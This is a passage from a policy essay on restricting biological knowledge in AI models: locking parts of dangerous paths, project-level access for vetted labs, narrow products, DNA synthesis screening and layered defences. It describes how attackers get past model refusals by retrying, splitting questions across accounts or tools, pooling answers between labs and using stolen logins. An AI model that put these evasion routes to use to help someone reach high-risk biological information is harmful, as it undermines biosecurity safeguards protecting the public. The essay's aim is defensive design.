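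Of these measures, only locking the rare necessary parts works against a person the company knows nothing about, so it should come first in the public tier. Models can already enforce such locks fairly well. According to SecureBio, the best ones refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions in BioTIER. But if only one part of a path is locked, and that lock fails one time in ten, the whole path is open one time in ten, and the attacker can try again.

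Locking two parts of each path would be safer, but it can block far more legitimate requests. In the earlier example, the paths were {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {D, E, F}. Locking A and E closed all three and blocked 1.5% of legitimate requests. Locking two parts of every path blocks at least 28.5%, which is the result of locking A, C, D and E. A company could hardly impose that on every biologist, but it might be acceptable for the public tier if researchers could get the parts they need elsewhere.

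This suggests unlocking only the parts each approved project needs, instead of unlocking nearly everything for all vetted researchers. Suppose one laboratory's project needs A and B. The company can unlock those two and keep C and D locked, which closes all three paths. Locking C and D for everybody would block 27% of legitimate requests, but this laboratory can do its project without them.

A second laboratory's project might need D and E. The company could unlock these and keep A and F locked, which would again close every path. But if the two laboratories pooled their answers, they would have A and D, which complete the second path. Project-level access therefore protects better against a lone insider than against a group. The company could compare projects before approving them, but it couldn't reasonably treat every pair of laboratories as potential accomplices.

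The present programmes do this only in part. OpenAI approves particular uses, but the examples in its terms range from vaccine development to supervised teaching, and approval appears to unlock a whole tier rather than selected parts. Keeping customers to their approved uses then depends on them following their applications and on OpenAI noticing if they don't. More specific applications would make OpenAI's monitoring more useful, but they would need frequent updates, and the delay might lead some researchers to use another model.

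A company can also offer a narrow product instead of a general assistant. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic lets enterprise customers outside its vetting programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for security weaknesses. A biological equivalent might analyse a laboratory's data without answering open-ended questions. This would limit what a user could collect, but it would suit routine work much better than exploratory research.

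The non-profit NTI has proposed a managed-access framework for biological AI tools. Developers should match access restrictions to a tool's risk, so that legitimate users can still get it. If tasks can be split, the risk assessment would need to cover what a tool adds to those already available, because two tools that each look low-risk could be used together to complete a harmful task.

The last remedy in the table applies when people use information to make physical material. One version is a review inside the laboratory. Infobae reports that OpenAI requires customers to have qualified people review GPT-Rosalind-6's output before it informs experiments, publications or other important decisions. This should catch honest mistakes and might stop a junior employee from deliberately misusing the output, but it is weaker against a laboratory head who chooses the reviewer.

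Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, offer a control outside the laboratory. But customers can split orders just as users can split questions, so each supplier may see only part of what a customer is buying. US government guidance from 2023 asks suppliers to screen orders and customers and to keep records. Records help a supplier compare one customer's orders, but suppliers must share information to find orders spread across companies. RAND has proposed a central system for collecting warning signs, which is meant to detect this sort of pattern.

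### Vetting people, buying time or adding layers

Even though content is hard to sort, a company can't replace partitions with vetting alone, because vetting only protects something if people who fail it can't get the same answers. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 comes close to relying on vetting alone within its own tier. Without any partition, a company would have to either give everyone everything, which makes vetting pointless, or close its strongest models to the public. Closing them is itself a very broad partition, and it would deny millions of people help with harmless questions in order to restrict a few.

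A more modest argument for partitions is that they make an attack slower and more expensive, since the attacker has to work without a model that has been given the goal. This seems right for novices, but well-resourced groups can absorb most of the added delay and expense.

Delay is also useful only if safeguards are put in place in the meantime. Some of RAND's proposed safeguards will take years, but open models lag by only about four months, so companies would have to keep their restrictions effective through many generations of models.

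RAND's strategy of August 2026 treats safeguards on AI models as one layer among several, so a person who gets past the partition should still face other obstacles, some of them outside the AI companies' control. If three layers each stop half of all attempts and their failures are unrelated, one attempt in eight gets through. But if all three stop the same careless people and miss the same careful ones, half get through.

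The second case is a danger for measures within one company. Project approval, identity checks and review of past requests all depend on knowing who is behind an account, so one stolen login can weaken all three. Controls on materials fail for different reasons, so they complement a partition better than another check on the same account would. However, they don't cover every kind of work, and they have their own loopholes.

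RAND's position is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't require the partition to be complete and it gives the delay a purpose. Its weakness is that those responsible for each layer can excuse its gaps by pointing to the other layers. A developer that wants to narrow its restrictions on public access because it expects suppliers to catch what it misses should first check whether they would. Where the other layers don't exist yet, it should assess the change as if the partition were the only safeguard.
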